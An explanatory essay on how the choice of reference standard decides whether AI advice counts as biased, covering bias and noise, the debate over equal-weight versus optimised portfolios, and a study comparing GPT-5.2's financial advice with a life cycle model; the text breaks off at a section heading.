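# Choosing a Standard for Judging AI Advice When Experts Disagree

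## What it means to call advice biased

People now ask large language models (LLMs) about money, health and the law. Half of Americans say they use AI for financial advice, according to MIT finance professor Taha Choukhmane, quoted in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*. Researchers who test such advice sometimes report that it is biased because, for example, it is too cautious, favors one product too much, or differs for women and men. To judge this, they have to compare the advice with a standard, such as the output of a financial model, a medical guideline or the verdict of a panel of doctors. Experts in finance, medicine and law often disagree about which standard to use, so the same advice can pass one evaluation and fail another.

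A reference standard is whatever an evaluator compares advice with to judge it good, bad or biased. Medical researchers use the term more narrowly. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, defines it as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has a condition, and reserves "gold standard" for a method that makes no errors. It also asks researchers to explain their choice of standard wherever alternatives exist. Some reference standards are norms, meaning rules or theories about how one ought to decide, such as a formula for the best portfolio. An evaluator can also use a standard that is not a norm, such as a record of what later happened to a group of patients.

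### The standard inside the claim

In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Danks and London (2017) define bias as deviation from a standard and point out that the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned only from the streets of Pittsburgh. It may be unbiased relative to the statistics of Pittsburgh driving, but it is substantially biased relative to those of the whole United States. Sometimes a developer has to choose which bias to accept. For example, an algorithm that allocates health care might learn from data that describe the population as it ought to be, which would make it statistically biased but unbiased by a moral standard.

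Advice is biased when it departs systematically, in one direction, from a stated reference standard. The definition matters because researchers can agree on every number and still not know whether they have found a bias. Choukhmane and co-authors asked 1,000 adults to write their own financial questions, put the questions to LLMs and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers through life. Women had about 4% less wealth than men at age 60. Roughly a third of this gap arose because the model changed its advice when the researchers labelled an identical question as a woman's. That change is a bias if identical questions deserve identical answers, but some of it may be sound if advice should reflect differences between women and men in life expectancy and income risk. Vereckey reports that Choukhmane allows for both readings and thinks the field has no clear benchmark for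 choosing between them.

One school of philosophers would deny that a claim of bias needs a standard. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a functional account, on which a bias is whatever steers a reasoner from inconclusive evidence to one conclusion among the many that fit. Human vision, for instance, assumes that light comes from above, and without some such assumption it could not settle on any picture of a scene. No norm appears in that definition. But in this sense every adviser has biases and needs them, so the word carries no complaint. Johnson grants that the account needs a further theory to separate good biases from bad ones, and there the standard comes back in. (Whether ordinary English has a neutral sense of "bias" at all is a separate quarrel; Berker (2025), in *Comments on Kelly*, argues against positing one.)

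Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, find that many studies of bias in social psychology lack a clearly stated standard of rationality. Presumably the experimenters used whatever standard seemed sensible to them, which a reader can neither check nor dispute.

### Four funds

When advice comes as a number, the definition turns into arithmetic:

bias = average of (advice − standard)

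Statisticians define the bias of an estimate in the same way, with the true value in the place of the standard.

Suppose an assistant tells a saver to split money equally among the four funds on offer. (The example and its figures are invented.) This is the 1/N rule, where N is the number of investments available. An evaluator might compare the advice with the result of mean-variance optimisation, which uses estimates of expected return and variance (how widely returns scatter around their average) to choose the portfolio weights with the best trade-off between the two. The table includes two optimised portfolios, which differ only because one analyst forecasts high returns on shares and another forecasts low ones.

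| | Advice | Optimiser, high forecast for shares | Optimiser, low forecast for shares | 1/N rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic shares | 25% | 45% | 15% | 25% |
| Foreign shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Government bonds | 25% | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Company bonds | 25% | 10% | 20% | 25% |
| All shares | 50% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Advice minus standard, all shares | | −20 points | +10 points | 0 |

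If the assistant gives every saver this answer, and the standard is the same for each of them, the bottom row is its bias. The assistant is far too cautious, somewhat too bold or exactly right, depending on the column. The last column is zero only because the advice is the same rule that serves as the standard. In general, switching standards changes the measured bias by exactly the difference between their averages, and the sign flips whenever the average advice lies between them. An evaluator who chose the standard after seeing the advice could therefore reach almost any verdict. There is a long-running dispute in finance over which column to trust.

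The advice and the standard each add up to 100%, so the gaps between them across all four funds always sum to zero, even if the advice is biased. An evaluator therefore has to look at one fund or one group of funds, as the table does with shares, or use a measure of distance that ignores direction.

### Bias and noise

Bias is error in a consistent direction, while noise is unwanted scatter in judgements of the same case. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, an excerpt from a 2021 book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, explains the difference with teams at a shooting range. A biased team's shots cluster tightly to one side of the bull's-eye, and a noisy team's shots scatter all around it. Someone who sees only the back of the targets, without the bull's-eye, can still measure the scatter but cannot tell which team aimed better. So an evaluator can measure noise without a reference standard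 for the right answer, but needs one to measure bias.

Noise can be large. In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman and Nesterak discuss an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters' judgements of the same case to vary by about 10%, when the figure was nearer 55%. Noise is defined as "unwanted" variation because some variety is welcome. Nobody wants all film reviewers to agree, and giving different portfolios to a student and a pensioner does not make an assistant noisy.

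Bias and noise combine in a simple way. If error is the average squared gap between advice and standard, then

average squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance is the noise term. Take the optimised portfolio with 70% in shares as the standard. The assistant that always says 50% has a bias of −20 points, no noise and an average squared error of 400. Now imagine a second assistant which, when the same saver asks three times, answers 40%, 70% and 100%. Its average is exactly 70%, so its bias is zero, but its average squared error is 600. Both assistants miss the standard by 20 points on average, but squaring counts large misses more heavily, so by this measure the unbiased assistant does worse.

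Statisticians sometimes choose a biased estimate because it is more accurate on average. Suppose that 30% of a population will catch a disease, and a researcher who does not know this estimates the rate from a random sample of five people. The share of the sample that falls ill is an unbiased estimate, with an average squared error of 0.042. Hahn and Harris discuss an alternative that starts by assuming every rate is equally likely and then updates on the sample, which amounts to adding one imaginary sick person and one imaginary healthy one. This pulls the estimate towards a half, so it is biased, but its average squared error is only about 0.025. The biased estimate has the smaller error for most possible rates, and on average across them, but not for every rate. Showing that advice is biased therefore does not show that it is worse than an unbiased alternative.

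### The ideal and the information at hand

To judge whether advice is biased, an evaluator has to decide how much the adviser could have known. In hindsight, the best advice in January was to put everything into the fund that rose most by December. Every adviser falls short of that standard, and hardly anyone would call the shortfall bias.

Philosophers disagree about whether a belief that follows the evidence can be biased. In *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), Thomas Kelly treats bias as systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness. He counts beliefs that rest on misleading evidence as biased because they depart from a norm of accuracy. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that people who once believed that the sun goes around the earth were wrong but not biased, because they were following the evidence they had. The reviewer prefers a norm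 of fitting belief to the evidence, with truth as the aim.

Psychologists in the 1960s built experiments around a standard of that kind. In the set-up Hahn and Harris describe, one bag holds 60% red chips and 40% blue, and another holds the reverse. A participant sees some chips drawn from one of the bags and says how likely each bag is. The standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If the two bags start out equally likely and the draw is three blue chips and one red, with each chip returned before the next draw, the rule gives a 69% chance that the bag is the mainly blue one. A participant who says 69% has made no error by this standard, even if the bag turns out to be mainly red. Participants tended to adjust their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, and researchers could call this a bias because they knew exactly what the evidence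 justified.

Investment advice is rarely such a clear case. An optimiser with the true expected returns would be an ideal, but nobody knows those returns. In practice, optimisers use estimates from limited past data, and the gap between these estimates and the true values is called estimation error. The 20-point gap in the four-fund example could come from a fault in the assistant's advice or in the optimiser's inputs, and the subtraction does not show which.

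### Agreement and being right

Many evaluations report concordance, the share of answers that match a chosen guideline or panel, which can differ from the share that are right. Suppose each case has one right answer, a guideline gives it in 80% of cases, and an assistant matches the guideline in 90%. The assistant could be right in anywhere from 70% to 90% of cases, depending on where it departs from the guideline.

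Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026), in *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, reviewed 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34 of them, the "correct" answer was a human reading of the same image that the AI had processed, or the reviewers could not establish where it came from. One commercial platform found 92.3% of diseased teeth when the standard was a consensus of people reading the same image, but 47.9% when it was blinded readings of a three-dimensional scan. This is probably because flat X-rays miss much of the disease. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed 27% of the cases confirmed by examining the tissue, while the three-dimensional scan revealed 89%. A person and an AI system reading the same poor image can therefore agree and both be wrong. The scan is a better standard,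 but it still missed 11% of the confirmed cases.

*The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* states that when nobody can determine the true condition with certainty, a study can only establish how well the test and the reference standard agree.

### Why experts disagree

Some expert disagreement comes from incompetence or conflicts of interest. *Why do experts disagree?* (Deroover, Knight and colleagues, 2022) lists both among ten causes, drawn from the literature and from interviews with experts. An evaluator can try to screen out such experts. Disagreement between capable and honest people is harder to deal with, and four causes account for much of it.

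The simplest disagreements among experts are about uncertain facts. Two blinded specialists who read 1,717 dental X-rays disagreed on 22% of the teeth, according to Alkhattab and Bokhary. Each tooth either had the disease or did not, and better scans would settle many of the disputes. More data can in principle resolve this kind of disagreement, but when the fact lies in the future, like the return on shares over the next thirty years, the data arrive too late for a saver who needs advice now.

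Experts can also apply different models to the same facts. If none of five people in a sample falls ill, one statistician may estimate the disease rate at 0%, while another adds two imaginary people, one ill and one healthy, and estimates it at one in seven, or 14%. Neither has made a mistake. With 500 people and still no illness, their estimates are 0% and 0.2%, and the difference hardly matters. More data can therefore remove a disagreement between models when the models converge, as these do. It helps much less when the experts disagree about which data are relevant, for example whether share returns from the 1950s are any use for predicting those of the 2030s.

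Differences in goals or tastes for risk are a separate source of disagreement. Two advisers may agree that a portfolio heavy in shares will probably leave a saver richer but has a one in ten chance of a painful loss just before retirement. One recommends it, and the other, who gives the loss more weight, does not. *A model of faulty and faultless disagreement* calls a dispute "faultless" when people weight the same evidence differently and each weighting is permissible. More market data will not resolve such a dispute. Asking the saver may show whose goals should count, but the answer expresses a preference rather than a fact about the world.

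Finally, experts may be answering for different jurisdictions or dates. Danks and London note that a self-driving car built for American roads would go badly wrong in the United Kingdom, where people drive on the left. Tax advice can go wrong in the same way when someone applies it in another jurisdiction or after the law has changed. Resolving this kind of disagreement requires no further research, because the experts often turn out to agree once the question specifies a place and a date.

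Real disputes mix these causes. In *One Size Fits None*, a study of LLM investment advice, Ross and Lo (2026) do not assume that any client has a single correct portfolio, because optimal portfolios depend on contested assumptions about expected returns, correlations and risk aversion. They instead test the structure of the advice, on the grounds that the right portfolio, whatever it is, should not depend almost entirely on one fact about the client.

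Evaluators of advice can choose among several kinds of reference standard:

- a theoretical optimum, such as the weights from mean-variance optimisation;
- a simple rule, such as 1/N;
- an official guideline, such as a medical society's recommendations;
- observed outcomes, meaning what later happened to the patients or the portfolios;
- a panel of experts, who supply answers or a rubric (a written list of criteria for scoring an answer);
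- tests that need no correct answer, such as whether advice changes when only an irrelevant detail does;
- a range of defensible answers, built from all the standards that competent experts can defend for the question.

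## The dispute over equal weights and optimised portfolios

Mean-variance optimisation comes from a 1952 paper by the economist Harry Markowitz. It gives the best portfolio for an investor who cares only about the average and variance of returns, provided the inputs are correct. The 1/N rule uses no information about the investments except their number. When researchers compared the two methods on real returns, optimised portfolios mostly failed to outperform the 1/N rule, although some economists have treated it as a beginner's mistake.

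### Calculating the optimum

An optimiser needs three inputs. The expected returns, written μ, list how much each asset should earn on average above the return on cash. The covariance matrix, Σ, is a table of the variance of each asset and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. Risk aversion, γ, is a number for how much the investor dislikes variance. The investor chooses holdings x that make

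expected return − (γ/2) × variance

as large as possible, and the solution is

x = (1/γ) Σ⁻¹ μ

where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. Multiplying by it is the matrix version of dividing by risk. Any money left over stays in cash.

If the assets are uncorrelated, each holding is the asset's expected return divided by γ times its variance. In an invented example, a share fund is expected to earn 6% a year above cash with a standard deviation of 20% (a variance of 0.04), and a bond fund is expected to earn 2% with a standard deviation of 8% (a variance of 0.0064). For an investor with γ = 5, the share holding is 0.06 / (5 × 0.04), or 30% of wealth. The bond holding is 0.02 / (5 × 0.0064), or 62.5%, and the other 7.5% stays in cash. A more cautious investor with γ = 10 would hold half as much of each fund, but in the same proportions, about 32% shares to 68% bonds.

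Researchers usually score portfolios by their Sharpe ratio and their certainty-equivalent return. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above cash divided by the standard deviation, so it measures reward per unit of risk. In this example it is 3.05% / 7.81%, or 0.39 a year, the highest that any mix of the two funds can reach. (Most studies report monthly Sharpe ratios, which are smaller by a factor of √12, so 0.39 becomes 0.11.) The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return the investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio. It equals the quantity in the first formula, about 1.5% above cash in this example.

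An even split of the two funds has a Sharpe ratio, or reward per unit of risk, of 0.37. This is only 5% below the optimal portfolio's ratio, although the proportion of shares differs from the optimum by 18 percentage points. An evaluator who compares weights can therefore judge the even split more harshly than one who compares performance.

### What happens when the inputs are estimates

In practice, investors put estimates from past returns into the formula, and small errors in the estimates can produce enormous errors in the weights. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006), in *1/N*, give an extreme example with two assets that each have an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, with a correlation of 0.99. The investor should hold equal amounts of the two. But if an analyst estimates the first asset's return at 9% instead of 8%, the formula puts 635% of the portfolio in the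 first asset and −535% in the second, so the investor short sells the second asset (borrows it and sells it) to buy more of the first.

With equal variances, each weight is proportional to the asset's own expected return minus 0.99 times the other's. That is 9 − 7.92 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 8.91 = −0.91 for the second. The weights are these two numbers scaled to add up to 100%. Because the assets move almost in step, buying one and selling the other looks nearly riskless, so the formula produces huge opposite positions from a one-point gap in expected returns.

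An error of that size is common. With ten years of data, the standard error of each asset's average annual return is 20% / √10, or 6.3 percentage points. The two averages would mostly share the same error, but the gap between them still has a standard error of 0.9 points. Even if the true returns are equal, a gap of a point or more will occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

Optimising a larger portfolio requires many more estimates. An optimiser needs 350 estimates for 25 assets (25 expected returns, 25 variances and 300 covariances) and 1,325 for 50 assets. The 1/N rule needs none, so it has no estimation error, and any flaw in it must come from ignoring information.

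### Equal division as a mistake

The most obvious weakness of 1/N is that somebody else chooses the N funds. A saver who divides money equally among a workplace pension's five stock funds and one bond fund ends up with 83% in stocks. If the plan instead offers one stock fund and five bond funds, the same saver ends up with 17% in stocks, even though their age, wealth and tolerance for risk haven't changed.

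Thaler and Benartzi (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, argued that some American savers do behave like this. A summary of the research, Chicago Booth's *Getting the Right Asset Allocation Mix*, describes data on 170 retirement plans with about $50 billion in assets, which the researchers sorted into three groups by the proportion of stock funds on the menu:

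| Stock funds as a share of the menu | Stocks as a share of savers' money |
|---|---|
| 37% | 49% |
| 65% | 60% |
| 81% | 64% |

The researchers calculated that a rational investor would raise the stock share only from 50% to 53% as stock funds went from a third of the menu to 87%. Savers' stock share rose by 15 points when the menu share rose by 44, which was a much larger response than the calculation predicted but much smaller than equal division would imply. Employers might also have chosen menus to suit what their workers already wanted. To check this, the researchers looked at one company that had changed its menu twice, and found that the share of money in stocks rose after each change.

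Later evidence from individual accounts weakens the charge. *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans* (Huberman and Jiang, 2006) examined the records of more than half a million savers in over 600 American workplace plans. Savers typically used three or four funds however many the plan offered, and fewer than one in 100 used every fund available. About a third of new savers who used two to five funds divided their contributions roughly equally, but they did so across the funds they had chosen rather than the whole menu. In plans with more than ten funds, the share of stock funds on the menu was not correlated with the share of money that went into stocks. In plans with ten or fewer funds, the two were correlated, but the correlation explained little of what people did.

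Huberman and Jiang point out that dividing money equally among a few chosen funds can be rational. But their data are less informative about extreme menus, such as one stock fund and five bond funds, because stock funds made up between 56% and 77% of the menu for more than 90% of the savers.

Even a naive rule may improve on people's own choices. According to *The Efficiency of Pension Menus and Individual Portfolio Choice in 401(k) Pensions*, most plans offered reasonable menus, but savers' own choices would cost them about a fifth of their retirement wealth over a 20-year career, more than a naive allocation would have.

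### Equal division as a rival

A finding about savers who follow menus does not show that optimised portfolios would serve them better. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal tested this in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), comparing 1/N with 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns, mostly from American shares. One model was the plain optimiser, which puts past averages straight into the formula. The others included Bayesian versions that pull extreme estimates towards a more moderate value, versions that forbid short selling, and minimum-variance portfolios, which ignore expected returns and only try to reduce risk.

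The test used only data that an investor would have had at the time. The researchers gave each model 120 months of returns, calculated its weights, and recorded what that portfolio earned in month 121. They then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process to the end of the data. They compared the portfolios on Sharpe ratio, certainty-equivalent return and turnover, which is how much of the portfolio had to be traded each month. None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of the three.

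The monthly Sharpe ratios in the 2006 draft show how much the optimiser loses without hindsight. ("Value" here refers to how cheap a company's shares are relative to its accounting value.)

| Data | Number of assets | Optimum fitted in hindsight | Plain optimiser, out of sample | Minimum variance, no short selling | 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 11 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
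| US industries | 11 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| National stock markets | 9 | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| US market, size and value portfolios | 3 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 20 size-and-value portfolios plus the market | 21 | 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| The same 20 plus four factor portfolios | 24 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

With hindsight, the optimiser beats 1/N in every row, by a factor of about three in the last two. Without hindsight, the plain optimiser loses in every row, and comes close only where there are three assets and few inputs to estimate. Its weights were sometimes absurd, ranging in the industry data from about −3.8 million per cent to almost 1 million per cent. This was partly because the researchers rescaled the weights to add up to 100%, which can mean dividing by a number close to zero. On the S&P sectors, the plain optimiser turned over 119% of the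 portfolio each month, compared with 3% for 1/N.

The headline finding says "consistently" because no model in the study beat equal division everywhere. In the last row, the minimum-variance portfolio without short selling has about twice the Sharpe ratio of 1/N, a statistically significant difference. In the first row, its ratio is less than half that of 1/N. An investor who knew beforehand which row applied could have beaten equal division.

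DeMiguel and colleagues use 1/N as a benchmark that a more complicated method ought to beat, and say they are not recommending it as the best policy for all situations. Its ranking also depends on the investor's risk aversion, γ. With γ = 1, 1/N came second on certainty-equivalent return, behind only the hindsight optimum, but with γ = 5 or 10 it fell to seventh. The drop is unsurprising because 1/N makes no allowance for risk aversion.

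The study also doesn't address most of the menu problem. Nearly all its assets are portfolios of shares, so it mainly tests equal division as a way to choose among shares. Savers in a pension plan also use equal division to decide how much to hold in shares, which may be the more important decision for them. But an earlier version of the paper included two datasets with shares, bonds and Treasury bills, and the results were similar. An evaluator could accept everything in the table above and still object to an assistant that puts 83% of a retired person's savings in stocks because the menu has five stock funds.

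### How much data an optimiser needs

A short derivation shows when the plain optimiser should beat 1/N. In the simplest case, the investor knows the covariance matrix exactly and estimates only the expected returns, from T months of data. S* is the true monthly Sharpe ratio of the optimal portfolio, and Sₑ is that of the equally weighted portfolio.

An investor with perfect knowledge holds (1/γ)Σ⁻¹μ. The expected return on that portfolio is S*²/γ and its variance is S*²/γ², so its certainty-equivalent return is

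S*²/γ − (γ/2)(S*²/γ²) = S*²/(2γ).

An investor with estimates holds (1/γ)Σ⁻¹m, where m is the list of past average returns. These are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but the errors cancel out over many samples, so the expected return is still S*²/γ on average. The errors do, however, add bets that earn nothing, and these raise the variance. If monthly returns are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average variance becomes (S*² + N/T)/γ², with each of the N assets contributing 1/T to the extra term. The average certainty-equivalent return is then

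S*²/γ − (γ/2)(S*² + N/T)/γ² = (S*² − N/T)/(2γ).

The investor who uses 1/N, and who divides wealth in the best way between the equally weighted portfolio and cash, gets Sₑ²/(2γ). The factor 1/(2γ) appears in both results and cancels, so the optimiser wins on average only if

S*² − Sₑ² > N/T.

DeMiguel and colleagues derive the same condition. The left side is the gain from knowing the best weights, and the right side is the cost of having to estimate them. Rearranging gives the months of data needed:

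| Optimal Sharpe ratio | 1/N Sharpe ratio | Number of assets | Months needed | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 25 | 209 | 17 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 25 | 977 | 81 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 25 | 3,087 | 257 |
| 0.15 | 0.12 | 50 | 6,173 | 514 |

The last two rows use the values that DeMiguel and colleagues chose to represent the American stock market, and they match the study's best-known figures of about 3,000 months for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50. The full formula also allows for errors in the covariances, which raises the requirement for 25 assets from 3,087 to about 3,240 months. Errors in the expected returns therefore account for most of the requirement.

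The 3,000-month figure depends heavily on how much better the true optimum is than an equal split. In one of the paper's simulated markets, where the two Sharpe ratios are 0.148 and 0.145, the requirement for 25 assets is 29,227 months. The formula also favours 1/N slightly, because it assumes the investor knows the best division between shares and cash, which a real investor would not. It applies only to the plain optimiser. The researchers relied on simulations for the more refined models, and found that the refinements reduced the data requirement only moderately.

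### Better forecasts

Defenders of optimisation reply that the optimisers had bad inputs. Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the use of short rolling samples to estimate expected returns, which often gives implausible forecasts. After a bad decade for shares, for example, it can imply that shares will keep earning less than cash. When they used longer samples, or made up plausible expected returns, their optimised portfolios beat equal weights out of sample.

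Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2025) restated the case fifteen years later, also under the title *In Defense of Optimization*. They say that the studies favouring 1/N extrapolated five years of returns. DeMiguel and colleagues, however, used ten years for their main results. They also tried a window that grew with each new month, but it helped the optimisers only slightly. Kritzman and colleagues add that the case for 1/N implies that all information about returns and risks is worthless. The condition derived above does not imply this. Information is worth S*² − Sₑ² to an investor who has it, but an investor with too few months of data loses more than that to estimation error.

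Investors can also base forecasts on information other than past returns. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimisation, in tests that include trading costs. These investors also gain from considering more assets, whereas each extra asset adds estimation error for someone who relies on past averages. An evaluator who accepts this still has to find out whether a given adviser can forecast.

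### Different markets and later data

Other researchers responded to DeMiguel and colleagues by designing new rules that did beat 1/N. Li (2016), in *Sample selection bias, return moments, and the performance of optimal versus naive diversification*, suspected that the test data had favoured these rules. Li tested 13 of them on a standard set of 25 American portfolios sorted by size and value, and all 13 beat 1/N. Li then tested them on 6,000 datasets built at random from American stock returns between 1926 and 2014. None significantly beat 1/N in more than 10% of these datasets, and most did significantly worse on average. Portfolios sorted by size and value have unusually wide differences in expected return, which puts 1/N at the greatest disadvantage because it ignores expected returns.

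The 10% figure probably understates how well the rules perform. Each dataset left only ten years for scoring, over which the standard error of a monthly Sharpe ratio is about 0.09, so even a good rule would often fail to reach statistical significance. The short scoring period does not explain the poor average results as easily. Li also found that switching between an optimiser and 1/N, based on the assets' past returns, volatilities and correlations, outperformed 1/N.

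Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original study with data up to 2023. Again no strategy won consistently, but the optimisers did better than before. By their count, significant wins on the Sharpe ratio rose from 5 to 19, out of 72 comparisons, and those on the certainty-equivalent return rose from 2 to 12. They suggest that more volatile markets helped the optimisers. Twelve of the 19 wins came from the size-and-value portfolios, the kind of data that Li had warned about.

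The replication also gives Kritzman and colleagues some support. The same strategies had 8 significant wins on the Sharpe ratio with a five-year window, 19 with a ten-year window, and 24 with a window that kept growing.

The choice of measure could change which strategy did better. On the dataset with 24 assets, the plain optimiser had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.42 against 0.19 for 1/N, but its certainty-equivalent return was 0.34% a month against 0.80%. The optimiser earned a small return but took very little risk, so it had the higher Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk. The certainty-equivalent return was calculated for an investor with γ = 1, who hardly minds risk, so it depends mostly on average return.

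Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, explain why the 1/N rule is so hard to beat. In their model, a single factor, such as the overall stock market, drives all the assets, and the rest of each asset's movement is independent noise. Averaging many assets cancels the noise and leaves the factor, which is the optimal portfolio in this model. In a simulated market of this kind, where the best possible annual Sharpe ratio was 0.50, the 1/N rule reached 0.41 with 5 assets, 0.475 with 25 and 0.497 with 100.

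The plain optimiser gets worse as the number of assets grows relative to the months of data. Yuan and Zhou's approximation for its Sharpe ratio, as a fraction of the best possible, is

√[(1 − N/T) / (1 + (N/T)/S*²)].

For 25 assets, 120 months and a monthly S* of 0.144 (0.50 a year), this gives 27%. If 1/N achieves 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio, the optimiser needs about 3,200 months to match it. This is close to the earlier result, which was reached by a different method.

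The same paper describes how to do better than 1/N. When there are few assets relative to the months of data, a mixture of 1/N and an estimated portfolio has a higher Sharpe ratio than 1/N alone. With many assets, the mixture has to include something new, such as portfolios that exploit known pricing anomalies or the predictions of machine-learning models. This worked well on past data, but the paper cautions that it is not guaranteed to continue.

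### Three standards in one dispute

An evaluator who finds fault with an equal split could be comparing it with the optimum under perfect knowledge, with the best rule that an adviser could actually have followed, or with some other simple rule. These are different standards. Simulated markets are useful here because the researchers know the true expected returns and covariances. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios from two such markets in the 2006 draft, where each estimated rule had ten years of data:

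| | 25 assets, about as noisy as US shares | 10 assets, much noisier |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum with perfect knowledge | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| Plain optimiser | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Optimiser that assumes a common factor | 0.145 | −0.005 |
| Minimum variance, no short selling | 0.118 | 0.140 |
| 1/N | 0.145 | 0.084 |

In the 25-asset market, an assistant that recommends equal weights comes within about 2% of the ideal. If the evaluator's answer key came from the plain optimiser, the assistant would fail badly for not matching a portfolio that earns almost nothing for its risk. In the noisier market, equal weights fall 43% short of the ideal, while a rule that needs no forecast of returns comes within 5% of it, so the evaluator could fairly criticise the assistant for recommending equal weights there. The best feasible rule differs between the two markets, and a rule that ranks near the top in one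 ranks last in the other.

With real data, nobody can fill in the top row. Researchers often substitute the optimum fitted in hindsight, but this is too high because it is partly fitted to chance patterns in the sample. By the algebra above, fitting the expected returns inflates the squared monthly Sharpe ratio by about N/T on average. Yuan and Zhou divided the S&P 500 into 100 portfolios and found that the hindsight optimum had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.63 over 778 months, against about 0.55 for 1/N. The optimum's squared monthly ratio is 0.22 and N/T is 0.13, so more than half of the squared ratio could be luck. They use the optimum only as a rough stand-in for the true one and call it infeasible.

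A shortfall from the ideal therefore measures the loss due to ignorance, and an adviser is to blame only for the part that available information could have prevented. To identify that part, an evaluator has to specify a feasible rule, apply it to the same data the adviser had, and score the rule and the advice out of sample on a measure that suits the client. If the advice does worse than 1/N on such a test, after trading costs and over a long enough period, its extra complexity has probably not helped. A departure from equal weights is much weaker evidence against the advice, since 1/N is itself only a benchmark, and its weights change whenever someone adds a fund to the menu.

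## How the choice of financial benchmark changes the verdict on AI advice

Researchers have compared the financial advice of large language models (LLMs) with what savers already do, the optimum of an economic model, a world index fund and the choices of human advisers. Some studies found the advice surprisingly good, while others found it too cautious or too risky. The studies used different LLMs and asked them different questions, so the choice of standard cannot explain every disagreement. But one team made several comparisons using the same method.

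### Present behaviour, the optimum and a better question

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults and had each write three messages to an LLM: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the coming year, and one asking how to invest. The messages averaged between 27 and 43 words. The researchers kept messages from the 952 people who passed checks on authenticity and relevance.

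The researchers built a life cycle model, which simulates a person's pay, job losses, taxes, investment returns and pension from age 22 until death. Economists use such models to calculate how much people should save each year and how much of their savings to hold in shares. The researchers used theirs both to simulate what would happen to people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year and to work out what those people should have done.

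In one simulated year, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 before tax and has $24,380 in savings. The researchers pick a random message from a survey respondent of similar age, income and job status, and replace the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 suggests keeping three to six months of expenses in cash and investing perhaps 15–25% of pay in broad index funds. A second LLM converts this advice into $44,378 to spend, $5,400 for cash and bonds, and $12,445 for share funds. The simulation then draws a pay rise and a year of market returns, and the person asks again at 27 with a new message. The researchers did this for 1,000 simulated people.

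The advice is a clear improvement on present behaviour. A third of the respondents held no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000. Nearly all the simulated people who followed the advice every year owned shares, and virtually all of them had more than $10,000 by age 30. They held about 65% of their savings in shares on average, and the proportion fell after age 45. This comparison favours the advice, because the simulated people always follow it and real people may not. When the researchers applied one year's advice to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion who owned shares rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points.

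The advice looks worse when compared with the life cycle model's optimum, because GPT-5.2 told people to save more than almost any saver in the model would want to. To summarise the gap, the researchers searched for the preferences that would bring optimal behaviour closest to the advice. The best-fitting risk aversion (γ) was 5.3, which is within the usual range, but the best-fitting discount factor (β) was 1.034. The discount factor is the weight a person gives to wellbeing next year relative to this year, and it is normally slightly below 1 because people prefer good things sooner. Someone with a β of 1.034 would care 2.7 times as much about wellbeing in thirty years as about the same wellbeing today.

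Three other departures stood out:

- After a job loss, income fell by about half and recommended spending fell by a similar proportion, although most people had savings to draw on. In the optimum, spending barely fell.
- In retirement, more than 98% of recommended withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings. In the optimum, almost nobody withdrew so little.
- GPT-5.2 rarely told people to rebalance, which means selling some of whatever has grown to restore the intended mix. When share prices rose, the proportion in shares rose almost one for one. Real households offset about half of this drift.

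For a third comparison, the researchers replaced the public's messages with their own prompt, which gave complete financial details and told GPT-5.2 to act as an adviser trained in life cycle planning. The estimated β fell to 0.99, and spending after a job loss fell less and recovered sooner. Rebalancing did not improve. Some of the gain probably came from better information. But the prompt also states that the client is single and does not care about wealth after death, and the optimum makes the same assumption about wealth. The researchers had therefore told GPT-5.2 part of the standard they would use to judge it. Its closer match to the optimum shows that it can follow such a standard, but doesn't prove that its earlier advice was wrong for the people who wrote the original messages.

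The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. When the researchers put the same message through the whole process five times, the recommended proportion in shares had a typical standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, so a single answer is weak evidence of a small bias.

### Which departures depend on disputed assumptions

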